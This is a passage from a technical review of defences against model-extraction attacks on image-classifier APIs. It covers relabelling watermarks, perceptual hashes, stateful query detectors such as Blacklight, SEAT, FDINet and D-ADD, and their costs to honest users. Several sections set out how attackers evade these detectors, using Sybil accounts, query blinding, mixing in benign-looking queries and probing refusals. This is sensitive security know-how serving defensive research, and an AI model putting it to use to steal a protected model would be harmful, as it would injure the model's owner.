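Szyller and colleagues tested the mapping on 10,000 handwritten digits, of which the API relabelled 121. They sent ten perturbed versions of each digit at each of five perturbation sizes and checked whether the code and the protected model's own label stayed the same.

At the smallest perturbation size, 93.0% of the altered versions of relabelled digits kept both the model's own label and the same code. Another 4.0% kept the label but got a different code, which would expose the false answer. In the remaining 3.1%, the label changed. At the largest size, these figures were 73.9%, 13.6% and 12.6%. Szyller and colleagues conclude that for perturbations of up to 0.1, about 85% of the relabelled images would stay in the attacker's training set.

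That conclusion holds for an attacker who checks one altered version of each image. An attacker who checks all ten, and discards the image if any gets a different answer, will remove more of the watermark. If each version had an independent 85% chance of matching, only 20% of the relabelled images would pass all ten checks. At 93% per version, 48% would pass. The real shares are probably higher, because the mismatches are likely to fall on the same few images, but they can't exceed the rates for a single version. A majority vote works less well for the attacker, since most versions of a relabelled image still get the same false label.

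The checks take ten extra queries per image but make the attacker discard few good images. Across all 10,000 digits, between 99.3% and 99.8% of the altered versions kept both label and code. Even if every version that changed came from a different digit, the attacker would discard at most 7% of the images at the largest perturbation and 2% at the smallest.

The hash picks images for relabelling more or less at random, so relabelled digits should be about as stable as the rest, but in these figures they changed far more often. The overall figures may count whether the decision to relabel stayed the same, rather than whether the code did. When an ordinary digit's code changes, it gets a new hash, and at this relabelling rate the new hash leaves it correctly labelled about 99 times in 100. This would explain most of the difference in codes, but not why the protected model's own label changed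 in 12.6% of cases for relabelled digits and in only 0.26% overall. The results need repeating before an owner relies on them.

MNIST is also an easy case, with small grey images on a plain background. Szyller and colleagues did not use the mapping in their other experiments, so those results don't show how well a copy learns the watermark when similar images share a false label.

### Perceptual hashes and other descriptions

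AMAO, the defence by Jiang and colleagues, recognises similar pictures without using the protected model. Its perceptual hash works as follows:

1. Shrink the image and convert it to shades of grey.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine.
3. Keep the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns, an 8 × 8 block, and compute their average.
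4. Write 1 for each number above the average and 0 for each number below it.

Small changes to many pixels mostly affect the fine patterns, which this method throws away. Jiang and colleagues also treat a new query as similar to a stored image if the two codes are close enough, even if they don't match exactly. They tune the threshold on examples. If each of the 64 bits flips 1% of the time, two codes match exactly only 53% of the time, but they differ in five bits or fewer more than 99.9% of the time.

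To tolerate small differences between queries, the API has to search a store of past queries. A keyed hash can't provide this tolerance because its outputs don't show whether two codes were nearly equal. An owner therefore has to choose between DAWN's method, which needs no memory of past queries but fails if one bit changes, and a tolerant search through a growing record.

Jiang and colleagues argue that DAWN's mapping copes only with small perturbations, not with data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies of its images, such as shifted or rotated ones. They report that their own hash recognised altered images from both augmentation and two extraction attacks with high accuracy. Szyller and colleagues expected activations to handle such changes because they come from the protected model, so the codes should be as stable as its predictions.

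This reasoning is too optimistic. A predicted label stays the same as long as the same class scores highest, but the code changes if any one of 100 activations crosses its median. In the MNIST test, the code of a relabelled digit changed while its label stayed the same about as often as its label changed. Neither paper compares the two methods on the same images, so it is unclear how much better the perceptual hash is.

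The perceptual hash has weaknesses of its own. It ignores colour, so two traffic signs that differ only in colour can get the same code. Mirroring a photograph reverses the sign of half the numbers in the transform, which can change many bits at once, even though a classifier should still label a mirrored dog as a dog. Because the method is public, an attacker can compute the code without querying the API and alter a photograph imperceptibly until its code is very different. The hash also works only on images, whereas an owner can read activations from a network that classifies text or tables.

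Szyller and colleagues mention two other ways to describe an input. One is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from them. This tends to discard small perturbations. The description is separate from the protected model, but the owner has to train the autoencoder. The other is to mask and bin the pixels. Masking leaves some pixels out, so a large change to one of them has no effect. Binning rounds brightness values to a few coarse levels, which removes small changes to many pixels.

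Binning by itself does not reliably give near-duplicate queries the same keyed hash. Suppose the owner groups the 256 brightness levels into bins of 32, and an attacker brightens a CIFAR-10 picture by one level. About one value in 32 moves into the next bin. A picture has 3,072 values, so around 96 of them change, and a single change is enough to alter the hash. Rounding an autoencoder's output and requiring an exact match has the same problem to a lesser degree.

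### Codes that are too coarse or too fine

The target layer largely determines how coarse the codes are. Layers near the input respond to small details of the pixels, so altering an image is more likely to flip some of their bits. Layers near the output mostly reflect the predicted class. A code from the last layer might be the same for nearly every clear picture of a dog, so relabelling that code would affect all those pictures. Szyller and colleagues use the middle of the network but don't compare layers.

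An owner can compare layers by measuring two rates for each. The first is how often altered versions of an image keep its code, which should be close to 100%. The second is how often unrelated images share a code, which should be close to zero. Leaving out features whose activations often fall near the median should improve the first rate without worsening the second much, because those features cause most of the flips. Using fewer bits improves the first rate but worsens the second. With 20 bits, a new image would match at least one of 100,000 others by chance about 9% of the time if images were spread evenly over the codes. Accidental matches would be more common than that because a network's features tend to rise and fall together, which makes the spread uneven.

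If the codes are too fine, the attacker can go back to comparing slightly altered queries, but Szyller and colleagues note that codes that are too coarse may let the attacker work out which inputs the API groups together. They think this would be difficult, because the attacker sees labels but not codes, and because a model's behaviour on artificial inputs is unpredictable. However, an attacker who keeps altering a dog picture that the API has falsely labelled "cat" will eventually reach a different code and get the label "dog" again. Finding a small region of "cat" surrounded by "dog" would make the attacker suspect a false label, though mapping the region takes many queries.

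Coarse codes also interfere with watermarking. In Szyller and colleagues' attack on MNIST, the attacker made 25,600 queries from 100 real digits, and the owner needed 109 false labels among them. If every altered digit kept its original's code, the queries would have only 100 different codes, and about 65% of such attackers would get no false labels. The others would get them in blocks of 256. The attack's alterations are large enough to change many codes, so the real outcome would lie between this and the intended one. Still, the better the mapping groups similar queries, the fewer independent chances the owner has to mark a copy built from a few originals.

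A good mapping would only partly protect BDPL. If the API gave one random answer to each group of similar queries, ten tiny variations of a query would get the same answer inside and outside the zone, and the simplest form of the attack on the zone's edges would fail. But the attacker could take larger steps and compare the answers from neighbouring groups. Those answers would still differ inside the zone and match outside it, unless each group were about as wide as the zone.

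### Consistency across accounts

An attacker with two accounts can send the same image from both, so false labels stay hidden only if the API gives every account the same answer. DAWN does this by using one key for all customers. A separate key for each account would help the owner trace a copy to whoever made it, but two accounts would then get false labels on different images, and comparing their answers would reveal nearly all of them. DAWN can still trace a copy to an account with a single key, because different customers usually send different images and so collect different false labels. BDPL also stores answers by query rather than by user.

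Defences that falsify answers only for suspicious users can't give every account the same answer. AMAO returns a stored false label only to users it has already classified as malicious, so an attacker can resend a doubtful image from a new account and get the true answer. Jiang and colleagues recommend judging a user only after more than 50 queries, so each new account can check about 50 answers, and checking 10,000 would take about 200 accounts. QUEEN has a similar weakness because it tracks how much each user has learned separately, starting from zero for a new account.

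An attacker can find the same inconsistency with a single account. AMAO answers truthfully until it classifies a user as malicious, and it keeps no record of those answers. The attacker can send a set of images early, wait until the account has a long history of suspicious queries, and send the same images again. If the API now falsifies one answer in 16, some of the labels will change. A keyed hash prevents this because the API gives the same answer to an image every time, starting with the first query.

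AMAO could close both gaps by giving everyone the stored false labels and also storing true answers. But honest customers would then get a false label whenever their image resembled an attacker's, which AMAO classifies users to avoid. Adaptive Misinformation comes closer to satisfying both aims. Its answers depend only on the image, so every account gets the same answer for a given image, and similar images usually get the same label. The exceptions are images with confidence near the threshold, where a small change can switch the API from one model to the other.

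## Detecting an attack from the history of queries

An owner who stores past queries to answer near-duplicates consistently can also search them for signs of an attack. Honest customers have little reason to send hundreds of slightly different versions of one picture, while many attacks can't work without them. Stateful detection handles each query in four steps:

1. Turn the query into a short description, either a list of numbers or a set of hashes.
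2. Compare it with stored descriptions, from the same account or from all accounts.
3. Compute a score and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold.
4. Store the new description for later comparisons.

After an alarm, the API can refuse the query, ban the account, delay its answers or change their labels. The owner usually sets the threshold by running honest queries through the detector and deciding how many false alarms to accept.

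PRADA, SEAT, FDINet and D-ADD are meant to detect extraction. Blacklight and one other well-known detector target attackers who search for an adversarial example by altering one image thousands of times and watching its label. Extraction attacks spread their queries over many images, so a detector's results against one kind of attack don't carry over directly to the other.

### Distances between an account's queries

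PRADA uses the standard Shapiro–Wilk score to check whether the distances between an account's queries still follow a bell curve. Jacobian-based attacks break the pattern because they mix original images with many slightly altered ones.

Yao and colleagues, who designed the rival detector FDINet, tested PRADA on four image classifiers. PRADA flagged at least 97% of 500-query batches from a Jacobian-based attack but at most 28% of those from Knockoff Nets, which sends ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, it also flagged 36% of batches from honest customers, a higher rate than for Knockoff Nets. *D-ADD* offers an explanation for the missed attacks: if all the attacker's images come from one collection, the distances between them can look as regular as those of an honest customer.

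PRADA measures the distance between queries in raw pixel values, so two pictures that look nearly the same can be far apart. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adding 0.05 to each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values barely changes its appearance but moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3072, or about 2.8. An attacker can also add dummy queries so that the distances follow the bell curve PRADA expects from ordinary use.

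### Similarity encoders

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, replaced pixel comparison with a similarity encoder. This is a neural network that turns each picture into 256 numbers, called its encoding, and gives similar pictures similar encodings. They trained it on pairs of images to minimise

|e₁ − e₂|² + max(0, m² − |e₃ − e₄|²)

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and an altered version of it, and e₃ and e₄ are those of two different images. The first term pulls altered versions together. The second pushes different images apart until they are a distance m from each other. The alterations included noise, rotation, cropping and changes of brightness.

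For each query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. It raises an alarm if the average is below a threshold. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set this threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images would trigger an alarm. The API then bans the account and clears its history, so an attacker needs one account per alarm.

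On a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels, two standard attacks, the boundary attack and NES, took on average 14,720 queries and 288 accounts, and 325,200 queries and 6,377 accounts, respectively, to produce one adversarial example. Each account therefore lasted about 51 queries, the minimum for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag an attack.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner also designed an attack against their own detector, called query blinding. The attacker alters each query so that it looks new to the detector but keeps its label. In the most successful version, a second neural network learned to make these alterations. The attack succeeded 76% of the time and took 97 accounts. It took only 12 accounts against a version of the detector that compared pixels instead of using an encoder, so the encoder increased the number of accounts needed about eightfold.

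Requiring 50 neighbours is poorly suited to detecting extraction. The Jacobian-based attack that turns 100 seed images into 6,400 queries over six rounds has produced only 32 versions of each seed after the fifth round, so no query can have 50 close neighbours until the sixth. An attacker who sends each query nine times to outvote false labels never reaches 50 neighbours either. Using fewer neighbours would catch these attackers earlier, but the threshold would have to be much stricter to keep false alarms at 0.1%.

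Wagner later co-wrote SEAT, which detects extraction with a similarity encoder. The encoder is trained on images altered to fool it, which makes near-duplicates harder to disguise. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues report in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) that SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model.

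Yao and colleagues trained their own version of SEAT for their comparison and tested it on batches of 500 queries. It flagged 69% to 91% of batches from attacks that alter images and 75% to 90% of batches from data-free attacks, with false alarms on at most 4% of batches from honest users. When attacks used ordinary photographs, it flagged about half of the batches on three of the four tasks but none on the fourth, which used pictures of faces.

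### Blacklight's hashes

DAWN's mapping fails if one bit of an image's code changes. Blacklight is more tolerant because it gives each image many hashes, most of which survive a small alteration. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compute an image's fingerprint as follows:

1. Round the pixel values to levels 50 apart, on a scale from 0 to 255.
2. Write the values in one long row and take every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such runs.
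3. Hash each run together with a secret random number.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

The API flags a query if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of any one earlier query. Changing one pixel value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. An attacker who doesn't know the secret number can't calculate which runs are in the fingerprint.

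Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on MNIST, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet against five attacks that search for adversarial examples. It detected every attack, typically within two to seven queries, though the boundary attack took between 19 and 48. When the API refused the flagged queries, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images.

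Blacklight compares each query with those from every account, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. In tests of both detectors, the one by Chen, Carlini and Wagner flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries because it clears its history after each alarm. Attackers who continued after being detected still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Li and colleagues didn't test Blacklight against extraction. They recommend training the protected model to resist adversarial examples transferred from other models, as a defense against attackers who train a copy. This makes the copy less useful for fooling the original, but the attacker still has the copy. Blacklight should catch extraction attacks that make only tiny changes to earlier queries, but not Knockoff Nets.

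### Comparing queries with the training data

A detector can catch attackers who send ordinary photographs by checking whether an account's queries resemble the training data. FDINet does this with activations from five layers of the protected model, whereas DAWN's mapping uses a single target layer. For each class, the owner chooses as anchors the training images on which the model is most confident. The model predicts a class for each query, and FDINet measures the distance between the query's activations and those of each anchor in that class, at each of the five layers. For CIFAR-10, which has 100 anchors per class, this gives 500 distances. A small neural network uses them to classify the query as benign or malicious, and FDINet raises an alarm if too many queries in a batch of 50 are classified as malicious.

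Yao and colleagues tested it against six extraction attacks on four tasks: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, faces and skin cancer images. It flagged between 80% and 100% of attack batches. On CIFAR-10, it also flagged up to 4.1% of batches from honest customers, which means up to about eight false alarms for a customer who sends 10,000 queries. On the other tasks, the rate was at most 0.3%. It raised no false alarms with batches of 500 queries.

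The results for photographs are partly due to how Yao and colleagues trained the detector. The small network needs examples of hostile queries, and on three of the four tasks these were different pictures from the same public collection the attacker used. A real owner wouldn't know which collection an attacker would use. The face recognition test is more convincing because it used different collections, and FDINet still flagged 84% of Knockoff Nets batches.

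D-ADD (2025) needs no examples of attacks. It stores the features of each account's most recent queries, which are activations from late in the network, and compares them with those of the training images. In the main experiments, this window held 16 or 32 queries. For each class c, D-ADD computes

d_c = |μ_r − μ_a|² + tr(Σ_r + Σ_a − 2(Σ_rΣ_a)^½)

where μ_r and μ_a are the average features of the training images and the account's queries. Σ_r and Σ_a are tables showing how the features in each group vary together, and tr adds up a table's diagonal. The first part is large if, for example, the account's "dogs" are on average unlike the dogs in the training data. The rest is large if they vary in a different way. The account's score is the average of d_c over the classes in its window, weighted by the number of queries in each. A customer who only sends dogs is therefore compared only with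 dogs.

An honest customer's images may also have unusual backgrounds or a different resolution. D-ADD allows for this by first moving each query's features partway towards the average features of the classes to which the model assigns high probability. This brings a recognisable image of a dog closer to the training images of dogs but has little effect on an image that resembles no class.

If an account's score is too high, the API returns a random label. With ten classes, a random label is wrong 90% of the time, so an attacker learns nothing from it. In one test, Knockoff Nets used 50,000 queries to copy a CIFAR-10 model. The copy reached 87.11% accuracy when the API had no defense, 77.2% under Adaptive Misinformation, which judges each query separately, and 12.42% under D-ADD. D-ADD worked equally well against a data-free attack that used only hard labels.

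Honest users of the CIFAR-10 model lost no accuracy, and the largest loss on any of the five models was 0.37 percentage points, on CIFAR-100. But these users' queries were test images from the same dataset as the training data. In a separate detection test, the honest queries were photographs of similar objects from another dataset. With the threshold set to pass 95% of them, D-ADD missed 3% to 6% of attack queries. At that threshold, the other 5% of honest queries would get random labels.

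Random labels also reveal to an attacker that the API has detected the attack. The attacker can send a clear picture of a dog several times and move to a new account if the label keeps changing. The owner could keep the label from changing by choosing each false label with a keyed hash of the picture.

### Catching altered repeats without flagging honest ones

A detector that recognises larger alterations will also mistake more unrelated images for near-duplicates. Hooda and colleagues derive a limit for detectors that flag two queries when their descriptions are at most τ apart. They assume that the distance between two descriptions is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images. If M is the average distance between two honest images, at most a share K_U·M/τ of honest pairs can be far enough apart to avoid an alarm. For a false-positive rate of α, τ can therefore be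 no larger than K_U·M/(1 − α), and the detector must miss every alteration larger than

(K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)

This limit is too loose to help an owner choose a threshold. It only rules out catching alterations at least as large as the average difference between two honest images, and raising α from 0.1% to 1% changes the limit by less than 1%.

Hooda and colleagues added random noise to 100 images and measured how often Blacklight and PIHA, another hash-based detector, recognised the altered images. They estimated false alarms on up to a million images. At every noise level, catching more altered images meant raising more false alarms. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

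Blacklight's rounding helps explain this. Noise of that size changes the rounded value of about 4% of pixel values. For ImageNet, Blacklight hashes runs of 50 values, so if the changes were independent, only about one run in eight would stay intact. That would be too few for a match, which requires more than half of the hashes to agree.

An owner can make Blacklight more sensitive by requiring fewer matching hashes. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold from 25 to 15 on CIFAR-10, the detection rate for boundary attacks with unusually large alterations rose from 40% to 95%. The false-positive rate also rose, from almost zero to 0.74%.

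These false-positive rates come from collections of mostly unrelated photographs, but many honest customers send near-duplicates. A fixed camera that sends 30 frames a second produces 51 almost identical pictures in under two seconds, enough for Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector to ban its account. Blacklight might refuse the second frame. A customer's program may also resend a picture after a lost connection.

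The owner can avoid most of this harm by answering near-duplicate queries with the stored label instead of refusing them. Before banning accounts automatically, the owner should record alarms for a while to see which honest customers trigger them.

### Attackers with many accounts

Sybil accounts weaken any detector that examines each account separately, because every new account starts with a clean history. Under D-ADD, an account can get at most about 16 correct answers before attack queries fill its 16-query window. Stealing a model with 50,000 queries would take at least 3,100 accounts, but the 10,000-query attack by Pal and colleagues would take only about 625. D-ADD also fills each new account's window with training images at the start, which makes the first attack queries somewhat harder to detect. How hard it is to open this many accounts depends on what the owner requires for each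 one, such as a payment card or a phone number.

FDINet tries to identify accounts that belong to the same attacker. It first removes accounts that look honest, then compares the distances for each remaining pair of accounts with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ. If it finds no significant difference, it treats the two accounts as colluding. In simulations with 100 accounts, two to 20 of them colluding, it classified more than 91% of pairs correctly.

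However, each simulated account sent 50,000 queries, and an attacker with hundreds of accounts would send far fewer from each. The test also did not reliably distinguish Knockoff Nets from Pal and colleagues' attack, because both used the same photographs. The test groups accounts that send similar images, whether or not the same person controls them.

B4B (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) is a different defense against Sybil accounts, for APIs that sell access to an encoder. Such an API returns a list of numbers describing each input, which customers use to train their own classifiers. B4B divides the space of possible outputs into buckets and counts how many each account has reached. A thief who wants to copy the whole encoder has to reach many more buckets than a customer with one task usually does, so B4B adds more noise to an account's answers as its count grows.

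It also applies a different secret transformation to each account's outputs, such as changing the order of the numbers. An honest customer can still train a classifier on the outputs, because the transformation stays the same for that account. But a thief who wants to combine outputs from several accounts needs extra queries to work out how they correspond. A classification API can't do this with its labels, because "dog" has to mean the same thing to every customer.

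### How attackers adapt

An attacker who knows that FDINet compares activations can make attack images look more like the training data. Yao and colleagues tested this by altering each query until its activations in a publicly available network were close to those of a real training image. On CIFAR-10, this reduced detection of Knockoff Nets from 80% to between 32% and 51%, depending on the network. About half to two-thirds of the batches would therefore go undetected, although Yao and colleagues call the decrease slight. Altering queries this way requires some of the original training images. Detection of data-free attacks stayed close to 100%.

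An attacker can also evade detection by mixing in queries that look honest until each batch passes. This raised the total number of queries to between 2.5 and 5.8 times the original 50,000. The extra queries are not entirely wasted, because the API also labels the added images correctly and the attacker can train on them.

D-ADD did better against mixing when the attacker had few suitable images. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images mixed into the attack, the copy was 27.46% accurate, while a copy trained on those 5,000 images and their labels alone reached 70.48%, so an attacker would do better to leave out the other photographs. But the CIFAR-10 images made up less than 10% of the total, so the test doesn't show what happens when half of the queries in each window look like an honest user's.

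Attackers can also wait for the owner to delete old queries. Li and colleagues suggest clearing Blacklight's history every day or two. They calculate that with daily clearing, an attacker who stops after each refusal and resumes the next day would need about three years to find one adversarial example. But an attacker who wants to check for false labels can send 10,000 images one day and slightly altered versions the next, when Blacklight no longer has the originals to match them against.

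If the owner instead keeps a fixed number of queries per account, an attacker can push out the old ones by sending random images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimate that with a history of 10,000 queries, sending these images would raise the cost of their best attack from about $20 to $1,500, even if the attacker knew when each alarm was coming.

Refusals also help attackers learn what the detector allows. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) used refusals to estimate how different a query must be from earlier ones to pass, then adjusted the attack's queries accordingly. This raised the success of six standard attacks from almost zero to almost 100% against stateful detectors including Blacklight. Those attacks were designed to find adversarial examples, but someone extracting a model could probe a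 detector in the same way. Returning a stored or false label gives the attacker less information than a refusal, provided the label stays the same when the attacker repeats the query.

### One history per account or one for everyone

The detectors differ mainly in how much history they keep and whose queries they compare.

| Detector | What it stores | Memory | Time to check a query |
|---|---|---|---|
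| Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Encodings of each account's queries | 512 bytes per query | Grows with the history |
| Blacklight | Fingerprints from all accounts | About 1,600 bytes per query | Nearly constant |
| FDINet | Anchors and the current batch | Doesn't grow with past queries | Doesn't grow with past queries |
| D-ADD | Features of each account's latest queries | 64 KB per account for a window of 64 | Under 5 milliseconds |

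All of these detectors need little enough memory to be affordable. Chen, Carlini and Wagner calculate that storing the queries of a customer who sends 1,800 a minute for 100 hours would take 5.5 GB, which costs about 14 cents a month. Blacklight would need about 17 GB for the same 10.8 million queries. With D-ADD, one gigabyte is enough for 16,384 accounts.

Search time is a bigger constraint for a shared history. Li and colleagues found that comparing the pixels of one ImageNet picture with those of a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight avoids this by looking up hashes in an index, which takes milliseconds. The nearest-neighbour search slows down as the history grows, so it is better suited to separate, shorter histories.

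A query history shared across accounts catches attackers who split near-duplicates among Sybil accounts, but it also creates false alarms that separate histories avoid. Two customers may innocently send the same news photograph or company logo, and the API would flag the second query. This will happen more often as the service gains customers.

Both designs reduce the privacy risk by storing encodings or hashes instead of pictures. With Blacklight, the owner can still compute a particular picture's fingerprint and check whether anyone has sent it. If the API refuses near-duplicates, customers can also find out what others have sent. Someone with a copy of a medical scan could submit it, and a refusal would suggest that another customer had already sent it. The API can prevent this by keeping a separate history for each account or by answering the query normally.

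## What honest users lose

If the API relabels an honest customer's query by mistake, the customer gets a false answer that looks like any other, whereas a refusal would have shown that something went wrong. The number of false answers honest customers receive depends on the relabelling rate, the detector's false-positive rate and the share of traffic that is hostile.

### Relabelling everyone or only suspects

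An API that relabels all queries at a rate ρ turns that fraction of its correct answers into wrong ones. If the protected model is right on a share a of honest queries, the loss of accuracy is about

ρ · a

A model with 93% accuracy loses about 4.7 percentage points of accuracy at a relabelling rate of 5%. The exact loss is slightly smaller because changing a label occasionally corrects a mistake. With k classes and evenly spread errors, these corrections reduce the loss by ρ(1 − a)/(k − 1), where ρ is the relabelling rate and a is the model's original accuracy. The reduction here is 0.04 points for ten classes and 0.35 points for two.

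If the API relabels only suspicious queries, the loss is about

φ · s · a

where φ is the false-positive rate and s is the share of flagged queries that the API relabels. With φ = 1%, the same model loses 0.93 points if the API relabels everything it flags. If it relabels one flagged query in 16, the rate AMAO uses for suspicious users, the loss is 0.06 points.

Strictly, *a* should be the model's accuracy on the honest queries that the detector flags. Detectors tend to flag unusual images, on which models make more mistakes. If the model is right on only 60% of them, a 1% false-positive rate lowers accuracy by 0.6 points instead of 0.93. The average loss is smaller, but it falls on customers whose answers were already the least reliable.

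### One hostile query in a thousand

Even a small false-positive rate can produce more false answers for honest users than for attackers, because nearly all queries come from honest users. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 of every million queries, and a detector flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. The API gives false answers to 950 of the attacker's queries and 9,990 queries from honest users.

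| False-positive rate | Honest answers falsified | Honest answers falsified for each hostile one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 53 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10.5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1.05 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.1 |

If h is the hostile share of queries and d is the share of these that the detector catches, the two numbers are equal at a false-positive rate of

φ = d · h / (1 − h)

In the example, this is 950/999,000, or 0.095%. If the API wrongly flags more than about one honest query in 1,050, most of its false answers go to honest users.

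Blacklight and the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner come close to that rate on ordinary test images. But both look for near-duplicate queries, so they would miss Knockoff Nets. D-ADD can detect that attack, but its 5% false-positive rate on benign photographs from another dataset puts it in the top row of the table.

During a large attack, most of the false answers go to the attacker. If 50,000 of a day's million queries come from someone running Knockoff Nets, the same detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, gives false answers to 47,500 of the attacker's queries and 9,500 honest ones. But the owner doesn't know when an attack will come and has to run the detector every day. With one such day a year, honest customers would get about 3.65 million false answers over the year, or 77 for each one the attacker gets.

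### Published accuracy for honest users

Several groups have measured how accurate a protected model remains for honest users. The Flowers-17 result in the table below comes from Kariyappa and Qureshi. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested their own defence in *ModelGuard* and also ran Adaptive Misinformation at thresholds of 0.7 and 0.4. Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN and ran Adaptive Misinformation at a threshold of 0.3. The last two rows come from *D-ADD*.

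| Defence and setting | Dataset | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Misinformation, strict threshold | Flowers-17 | 98.2% | 91.1% | 7.1 |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.7 | CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 92.42% | 1.28 |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.3 | CIFAR-10 | 92.74% | 90.15% | 2.59 |
| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.4 | CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 74.30% | 0.81 |
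| Adaptive Misinformation, threshold 0.3 | CIFAR-100 | 76.12% | 74.45% | 1.67 |
| QUEEN, threshold 0.2 | CIFAR-10 | 92.74% | 90.01% | 2.73 |
| QUEEN, threshold 0.2 | CIFAR-100 | 76.12% | 74.23% | 1.89 |
| QUEEN, threshold 0.2 | Caltech-256 | 86.84% | 83.16% | 3.68 |
| ModelGuard, top class fixed | CIFAR-10 | 93.70% | 93.70% | 0 |
| ModelGuard, top class fixed | CIFAR-100 | 75.11% | 75.11% | 0 |
| D-ADD, window of 16 queries | CIFAR-10 | 94.27% | 94.27% | 0 |
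| D-ADD, window of 32 queries | CIFAR-100 | 74.53% | 74.16% | 0.37 |

Losing two or three percentage points of accuracy matters more when the model makes few mistakes. QUEEN raises the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 7.3% to 10.0%, so honest users get over a third more wrong answers.

The rows aren't a ranking of the defences, because each group trained its own models and chose how strongly to protect them. ModelGuard is designed never to change the top class, so it doesn't reduce top-class accuracy. The thresholds for QUEEN and Adaptive Misinformation apply to different quantities.

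Even the results for a single defence, Adaptive Misinformation, are hard to reconcile. One group's CIFAR-10 model lost 2.59 points of accuracy at a confidence threshold of 0.3, twice as much as another group's lost at 0.7, although a lower threshold should harm honest users less. The threshold could explain this loss only if the model correctly classified at least 2.59% of test images while giving their top class less than 30%, which is unlikely for a ten-class model that is 93% accurate. Both groups used the same architecture, so the difference probably lies in how they trained or implemented the defence.

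The formulas for BDPL and AMAO give a rough estimate of how much honest users lose. BDPL flips 46% of answers near the boundary at its main setting. Suppose 10% of honest queries fall there and the model is right on 70% of them. The flips correct many mistakes and create new ones, so accuracy drops by only 10% × 46% × (70% − 30%), or 1.8 points, although 4.6% of all answers differ from what the model predicted.

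AMAO does not falsify an honest user's answers until it classifies that user as malicious. It then falsifies one answer in 16, which lowers the accuracy that user gets by 5.8 percentage points if the model is 93% accurate. AMAO also trains the protected model to resist adversarial examples, and this kind of training often makes a model less accurate on ordinary images for every user.

### Which users get the wrong answers

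Most of these accuracy figures come from test images that closely resemble the training data. A detector is more likely to mistake real customers' images for an attack when they differ more from that data.

*D-ADD* measured this effect on a simple detector that, like Adaptive Misinformation, flags queries on which the model has low confidence. With the threshold set to let through 95% of honest queries, the detector missed 5% of attack images when the honest queries came from the MNIST test set and 57% when they came from USPS, another collection of handwritten digits. The attack images were the same in both tests, but the model was less confident on the USPS digits, so letting 95% of them through required a lower threshold. An owner who kept the stricter MNIST threshold would catch more of the attack but falsify far more than 5% of the USPS answers.

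Each defence also concentrates its errors on particular customers. Adaptive Misinformation harms those with blurred or unusual pictures, and BDPL harms those with borderline cases. If a lender used a BDPL-protected model to decide who earns enough for a loan, most applicants would get the model's real answer, but those near the decision boundary would get a nearly random one.

QUEEN, by contrast, falsifies answers about typical images once a user has covered enough of a class. Chen and colleagues estimate the number of correct answers a user can get in the sensitive region of a class as t(d/r)², where t is the threshold, d is the radius of the region and r is the radius that each query covers. If d is 40 times r and t is 0.2, the estimate is 320 answers. A regular customer could pass this limit just by sending ordinary photographs of dogs. The accuracy in the table is therefore a poor predictor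 of what a particular customer will experience, since the loss may range from nothing for someone who sends a few queries to a lot for a heavy user.

D-ADD classifies each account by its recent queries, so its mistakes can affect nearly all of one customer's answers. Suppose it wrongly flags five accounts in 100 and gives them random labels from ten classes. If all accounts send equally many queries to a model that is 94% accurate, average accuracy falls by about four points. That loss falls entirely on the five flagged customers, who get the right label only a tenth of the time. An owner who monitors only the average could mistake this for a slightly worse model.

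Giving near-duplicate queries the same answer makes errors harder to correct. If each query had an independent 5% chance of a false label, a customer could send a picture three times and take the majority answer, which would be false only 0.7% of the time. If the API always repeats its answer, the majority is still false 5% of the time. The same problem affects a program that takes the most common label over 30 frames of a video.

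Grouping queries in this way also spreads the errors less evenly across users. For example, 100 factories might each photograph thousands of copies of their own product from a fixed position. If the API treats each product as one group and relabels 1% of groups, it will on average mislabel every picture from one factory and none from the other 99.

### Confidence scores and delays

Many customers use the model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust. A clinic might accept results with a probability above 95% and send everything else to a doctor. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers given with 95% probability are right.

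ModelGuard-S, a version of ModelGuard, keeps a list of earlier predictions for each class. For a new query, it returns the first prediction on the list that is close enough to the true one. If none is close enough, it adds the true prediction to the list. The distance is the sum of the changes to all the probabilities, and Tang and colleagues mostly allowed up to 1.0. If the list for dog begins with 0.99 dog and 0.01 cat, a new prediction of 0.51 dog and 0.49 cat is 0.96 away, so the API would report near certainty when the true prediction was almost evenly split. The table counts this as no loss because the label is still "dog".

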